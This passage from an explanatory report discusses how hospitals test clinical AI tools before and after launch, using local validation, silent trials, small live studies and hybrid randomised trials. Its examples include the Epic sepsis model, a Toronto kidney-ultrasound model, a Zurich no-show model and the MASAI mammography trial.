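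Whether the company should cancel the flagged pilots depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose each pilot costs $50,000. A flagged pilot has a one in four chance of success, so it is worth running only if a success would bring in more than $200,000. For an unflagged pilot, which has a two in three chance, the threshold is $75,000. If a success is worth an amount between those two, the company should run only the unflagged pilots. At $150,000 per success, for example, running all 100 pilots would earn $1 million after costs, while running only the 36 unflagged ones would earn $1.8 million.

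Outside that range, the rating should not change the decision about whether to run a pilot. If a success is worth $1 million, even the flagged pilots are worth running, and cancelling them would cost the company $12.8 million. If a success is worth $50,000, none of the pilots is worth running.

A flagged pilot is also less likely to fail when fewer pilots fail overall. If only 20 of the 100 pilots were going to fail, the same rating would flag 16 failures and 32 successes, so a third of the flagged pilots would fail. A company therefore needs to know its own failure rate to interpret a flag. Published rates are little help because they depend so much on what counts as failure.

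Organizations can also redesign a flagged pilot instead of running it as it is or cancelling it. Suppose a success is worth $150,000 and a redesign costs $10,000 per pilot. Redesigning and running all 64 flagged pilots would then be better than dropping them if the redesign saved at least 10 of the 48 that would otherwise fail. With odds like these, it is usually better to examine a flagged pilot more closely than to cancel it.

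### When people act on a warning

The framework's creators defend it in roughly this way. Greenhalgh and Abimbola (2019), in *The NASSS Framework*, write that NASSS does not offer a "predictive or formulaic solution". They want teams to use the framework to find complexity, reduce it where possible and get help with the rest. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*, which applied the framework to a completed programme, adds that some of the interactions it uncovered were not fully knowable at the time. If so, no complexity rating made then could have fully forecast them.

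The defence is reasonable, but it does not remove the need for evidence about prediction. *Beyond Adoption* set out to "help predict and evaluate" success, and suggested using NASSS to identify technologies with a limited chance of lasting adoption. That is a forecast, even without a number. Redesign also costs money, which a team wastes if it simplifies the wrong part of a project. A warning is worth acting on only if it is right more often than the team's own guess.

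It is hard to find out whether a warning was right once people have acted on it. After the assessment of the schizophrenia dashboard, the Swedish team chose a simpler design with fewer links to other systems, and that version is now entering routine care. The warning may have saved the project, but the original might have succeeded eventually, or the new version might have done better for some other reason.

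A Norwegian project raises the same difficulty with AI. Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, used NASSS throughout the purchase and introduction of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. Their interviews before the launch showed that clinicians did not trust the software. The health trust then checked it on 1,600 local images, found it performed about as well as the supplier had said, and introduced it at all five sites. In the first six months, staff sent 1,500 patients home immediately.

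Clinicians might have ignored the software without the assessment, but this is untested because no comparable hospital went ahead without one. The assessment also did not prevent the mistake of launching the software without consulting the radiographers, who became its main users.

Suppose the invented company redesigns all 64 flagged pilots and rescues half of the 48 that were going to fail. Then 24 of the 64 fail, or 38%, compared with 33% of the unflagged pilots. An evaluator who looked only at the outcomes would conclude that the rating was almost worthless, even though it had helped save 24 pilots. If the company instead cancelled every flagged pilot and counted the cancellations as failures, the rating would seem right every time, even though 16 of those pilots would have succeeded.

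The company can avoid both mistakes by having outsiders rate every pilot before it starts and showing the ratings to a randomly chosen half of the teams. The other teams can't act on ratings they haven't seen, so their outcomes show how accurate the ratings were. Comparing the two halves shows whether seeing the ratings helped. Accurate ratings might not help if nobody knew how to save the projects they flagged.

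## Which tests before launch predict performance in the field

Complexity ratings and readiness scales depend on what people think of a project. A team can also test the tool itself before launch, though tests cost more as they get closer to routine use. In the hypothetical ward example, the hospital could run the tool on last year's records within a few weeks. It could then run the tool on current patients with the warnings hidden, show the warnings to nurses on one ward, and finally compare randomly chosen wards with and without the tool.

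### Validation on local records

In local validation, a hospital runs a finished model on its own past records and compares the predictions with what happened. The test can reveal that the model is less accurate than the supplier said, or that it raises more alarms than staff could answer. Because the patients, data and clinicians' decisions are already fixed, it cannot show whether the data would have arrived in time or what staff would have done with a warning.

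The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of why this matters. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The records-software company Epic Systems released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

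In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations. They found an AUC of 0.63 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). At a threshold Epic recommended, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations. Of every 1,000 patients, the model therefore flagged about 180, of whom about 23 had sepsis, and missed about 47 others who had it.

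The two results differ partly because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient had it. The Michigan team also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, which are of little use. A hospital that validates a model has to make the same choices about how to define the condition and which alerts to count.

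Validation at another hospital is a poor substitute for local testing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 visits to four American health systems, with each threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

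| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better everywhere, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases varied between hospitals from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its nurses too many alerts.

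A model with a high AUC can still produce too many false alarms. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was only 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis because the condition was more than three times as common there. A hospital should also calculate how many alerts each nurse would get per shift and how many of them would be correct.

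The four health systems tested version 2 after they had switched it on, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues used those orders to identify suspected infections. An alert could therefore have led to the orders that were later counted as evidence that it was correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small. Testing both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals were relying on the alerts for patient care.

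### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the tool on live cases and hides the output from staff. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents such trials as a response to the lack of local evidence on how AI tools perform. The data are current and arrive as they would after launch. Clinicians' behaviour does not change, because they don't see the output.

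Models often do worse on live data. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of models for 12 laboratory prediction tasks, in which the AUC was generally several percentage points lower than on old records. One likely reason, according to *DEPLOYR*, is that some information in the database was not available at the moment of prediction. *From compute to care* describes how a hospital team found unexpected faults in its models and data feeds during a silent period and a phased launch, and made numerous updates before the full launch.

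Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022, *The silent trial*) tested a model at a children's hospital in Toronto that uses ultrasound images to predict which swollen kidneys in infants will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on old images the developers had held back for testing. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney at the threshold the team had chosen.

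The team first suspected a change in patients, because the infants in the silent trial were younger and the mix of left and right kidneys was different. Adjusting the model for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image file format. The model had learned from JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. A retrained model then scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

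Testing on more of the old images would not have exposed this fault, because they had all been processed the same way. The second trial also shows that an AUC of 0.91 does not prove a tool is ready. Of its 711 kidney scans, 75 were of obstructed kidneys. The model flagged nearly all of these but also about 300 of the others, so only about one flag in five was right. Kwong and colleagues had deliberately set the threshold to miss few cases, which is sensible if a flag leads to a closer look but would be dangerous if it led straight to surgery.

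Silent trials have no agreed standard. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 eligible studies of clinical AI after the development stage and described the evidence from silent testing as "conceptually unsettled". *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that predict deterioration in hospital patients, reports that silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months.

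The number of cases matters more than the number of months. If ten patients a month deteriorate on the invented ward, a silent trial of average length would include 44 of them. If the tool flagged 35, its true detection rate could be from about 65% to 89%.

Hospitals can also use the results to choose a tool's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes NHS staff doing this with software that had analysed chest X-rays without showing radiologists its findings.

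A silent trial cannot measure uptake, because staff never see the output. The trial can show that the ward tool would produce 40 warnings a shift, which might be reason enough to stop, but not whether nurses would open the tab, believe a warning or act on it.

*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at the University Hospital of Zurich to predict which patients would miss an MRI appointment. Its AUC was 0.65 on old records and 0.61 during a 13-month silent test. The hospital's records had changed in the meantime. "None Given" as the reason for the appointment had been a strong predictor, but it was becoming much rarer. The silent test revealed the drop in performance and let the team rehearse sending predictions to staff, but it could not show how many patients would answer the phone. When staff began to call the high-risk patients, 42%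 did not answer.

### Small live studies that record behaviour

A small live study shows the output to a few users and records what they do. The model version and the site stay fixed, and the users are often volunteers. The study usually has no comparison group, so it cannot establish a benefit.

Measuring behaviour takes much less data than measuring benefit because the behaviour happens more often. With 100 warnings, the hospital could estimate the share that nurses act on to within about 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if only a few nurses received them all. It would need about 6,400 patients to detect a fall in intensive care transfers from 10% to 8% of flagged patients.

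DECIDE-AI, a guideline that an international group of experts published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report about such studies. Researchers should describe who the users were, what training they had, and where the tool fitted into their work. They should report how much people used the tool, whether they used it as intended, and whether it changed the workflow. They should also report how often users departed from the tool's advice and why, how easy users found it to use, how their use changed with practice, what errors occurred, and whether anyone modified the tool during the study.

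These questions would have been useful at Penda Health, where clinicians gave version 1 of AI Consult excellent ratings but often did not use it. A report that followed DECIDE-AI would have included both facts. But the guideline covers only reporting and sets no pass mark, so a team could follow it fully when describing a tool that everyone ignored. The hospital has to decide beforehand how much use is enough, for example that nurses re-examine at least half of the correctly flagged patients within 30 minutes.

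*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends that a workflow pilot also check how quickly the output appears, whether alerts reach the right person, and what happens when the software fails. Some of these problems appear only at scale; Penda's tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. A small pilot can also miss rare errors, as Taco Bell's may have.

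The review of deterioration models contains weak evidence that live testing helps. Half the groups it covers ran small clinical trials, which lasted ten months on average, and every group that reported lower hospital mortality was among them. But judging by the percentages in the review, only about four groups reported lower mortality. Teams that run trials may also be more careful in other ways, and they are better placed to detect a fall in deaths.

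### Trials that measure both benefit and use

A randomised trial adds a fair comparison, so it can show whether the tool helps. To tell an intervention failure from an implementation failure, it must also record how people use the tool. In 2012 Geoffrey Curran and colleagues proposed hybrid designs, which do both. The first kind mainly tests the benefit and also records how people use the treatment. The second mainly compares ways of getting people to use it, such as coaching, and also records the benefit. The third gives both questions equal weight. The first kind suits most new AI tools because their benefit is still in doubt.

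The Zurich hospital's phone calls show what the extra measurement is worth. Over nine months, staff phoned 274 patients whom the model considered likely to miss their appointment, and left 460 similar patients as a control group. (The assignment was not fully random, because on days without calls all the high-risk patients became controls.)

| | Patients | Missed the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 460 | 22.0% |
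| All patients phoned | 274 | 21.9% |
| Answered | 158 | 18.4% |
| Did not answer | 116 | 26.7% |

McMahon and colleagues attribute the disappointing result partly to the number of patients the calls did not reach, but the calls seem to have made almost no difference even to those they did reach. Patients who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't, but people who answer their phones may be more reliable anyway. The control group can be used to check this. If 42% of the controls would also not have answered, and those people missed 26.7% of their appointments, then the remaining controls must have missed about 18.5% to give the overall rate of 22.0%. Patients who answered a call missed almost the same share, 18.4%.

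The hospital might otherwise have spent money on repeat calls. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. By a rough calculation, the calls could have raised or lowered the overall rate by up to 6 percentage points. Even so, the best guess is that the hospital needs both a better intervention and a better way of reaching people. The model was also weaker than expected. On old records, 31% of the 20 patients it ranked riskiest each week had missed their appointments, compared with 22% of the high-risk controls in the trial.

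Hybrid trials are expensive, and their results may not hold for other sites or later versions of the tool. They can also be too small to detect a modest benefit, as the Penda trial was.

### A case where earlier evidence held up

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

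Earlier studies had been encouraging. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that Transpara correctly classified most cancers found by screening and identified about half of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which a commercial AI system raised readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) from 83% to 86% and their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) from 77% to 79%. The guidance also reports that AI was only about as accurate as radiologists had been in ordinary screening. A cautious reader would have expected a small gain in accuracy at best and a large saving in work.

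The trial found both. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates and reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the other figures, from the trial's latest results for nearly 106,000 women.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
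|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial used interval cancers as its main outcome because some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms, and finding them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that screening had caught dangerous tumours earlier. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore narrowly met its aim of ruling out a 20% increase, but it did not establish a decrease.

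The saving in work was easy to predict. If a tenth of mammograms score 10 and are read twice, while the rest are read once, the average number of readings per woman falls by 45%, from 2 to 1.1. Uptake was hardly in doubt, because the screening programme decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. A radiologist who distrusted the software would still have saved the second reader's time. The ward tool, by contrast, has an effect only if a nurse chooses to act.

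MASAI is a single trial of one product in one country. England is now starting a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Staged evaluation, BenchmarkCards and FRAME

Two recent proposals are meant to connect benchmarks to tests like these. Raman and colleagues, who broke down the fall from 95% to 34% in the medical chatbot experiment, want benchmark designers to publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form for recording details such as who wrote the test questions, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, and whether its answer counts as the final decision. A hospital would then add a column on whether each assumption holds for its own patients.

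The staged evaluation starts from the card. The hospital collects a sample of real conversations, checks how much the model's performance drops on them, and improves the model if the drop is large. It then ranks its assumptions about what people will do with the answers, looks for existing evidence, and runs behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important assumptions still unresolved.

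This order makes sense because a hospital can fix problems that are cheap to fix before it pays for an expensive test. Raman and colleagues answer the cost objection by saying that the first checks need only a few samples from the place of use. A few samples will reveal common problems but not rare ones, and the later stages can cost as much as any other trial. The protocol was designed with language models in mind and has no separate stage for running the tool silently on live hospital systems, which is how the Toronto team found the fault in its tool.

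So far Raman and colleagues have applied these ideas only to completed studies. They acknowledge that BenchmarkCards are "proposed but not validated". No hospital has yet shown that filling one in improves its decisions.

FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University, would test how people use AI without requiring each organisation to run its own study. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of people, working remotely, would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Participants would report how they used a system, adapted it to other purposes or gave up on it. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into measures such as usefulness and friction. FRAME is still developing the sandbox and the hub.

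Simulated users did much better than human participants in the chatbot experiment, so testing with real people is a clear improvement. But a panel member at home doesn't have a queue of patients, an ageing records system or a manager. FRAME might show that people misread a warning, but it is unlikely to show that a ward has nobody free to respond.

### Do models change faster than trials finish?

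Critics often object that long trials test obsolete software. The MASAI trial began enrolling women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 was available by the time those results came out.

The objection is weaker when the trial succeeded, because a much cheaper test can check whether the new version is at least as good. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports such a test on stored Norwegian mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the old one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were similar, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A screening programme that upgraded would have some reason to expect MASAI's results to hold, provided the new version did not also give the top score to many more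 healthy women.

Old versions also stay in use for a long time. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a replacement. Findings about people may remain valid even longer, since a better model will not make patients in Zurich answer the phone more often.

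The objection is stronger for chatbots, because a new version may ask different questions or give longer answers, and users may respond differently. Repeating the accuracy tests would not detect a change in how users respond, so a hospital should also repeat the small live study. The hospital needs another randomised trial only if the new version changes what users do, or if the original result was close enough that a small change could reverse it.

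### A register of predictions and results

MASAI and the Epic model show that earlier tests can be right or wrong, but not how often. Measuring that would take a register of many projects, with the test results entered before launch and the field results afterwards. Raman and colleagues propose something similar for language models, a database of trials and of which assumptions held, inspired by the registries for clinical trials. To measure prediction, each entry would need:

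- the tool's version, the site and the intended use
- the result of every test before launch, including failed ones
- a forecast with a probability, such as a 60% chance that nurses will act on half the warnings and transfers will fall within a year
- use, benefit and harm on a date fixed in advance, even if the project has ended

Researchers could then score the forecasts by the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If 40% of projects succeed, forecasting 40% every time gives an error of 0.24. Suppose a good silent trial separates the projects into two equal groups with success rates of 60% and 20%. Forecasting those rates would lower the error to 0.20. If a small live study separated the projects into two equal groups with success rates of 75% and 5%, the error would fall to 0.12, and the study would probably be worth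 its higher cost.

A register of about 45 projects would usually be enough to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 20%, but detecting a difference between 50% and 30% would take about 190.

If hospitals drop every tool that does badly in a silent trial, nobody learns how many of those tools would have succeeded in the field. For low-risk uses, such as appointment reminders, organisations could agree to continue with a few randomly chosen tools that narrowly fail. That would be unacceptable for a sepsis model that misses most cases. Suppliers may also leave out bad results, so buyers would have to require them to register each test before it starts.

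Until such a register exists, a hospital has to choose tests by which failures each could expose. No test before launch can catch a problem that arises later, such as a change in patients or the loss of trained staff.

| Kind of failure | Cheapest test likely to catch it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The model is inaccurate for local patients | Local validation | Missed cases at the planned threshold |
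| There are too many false alarms | Local validation | Alerts per nurse per shift, and the share that are right |
| Live data are late, missing or in a different format | Silent trial | A drop in accuracy compared with old records |
| The software slows down under load | Silent trial at all sites at once | Response times at the busiest hour |
| Users do not see the output or do not act on it | Small live study | Logs of what users opened and what they did next |
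| Users follow bad advice | Small live study with expert review | How often users follow sound and unsound advice, counted separately |
| The follow-up does not reach patients | Small live study | The share of flagged patients who get the call, test or visit |
| People use the tool as intended and it does not help | Hybrid randomised trial | Outcomes and use in both groups |
| The benefit depends on one unusual site | Hybrid randomised trial at several ordinary sites | Differences in benefit and use between sites |
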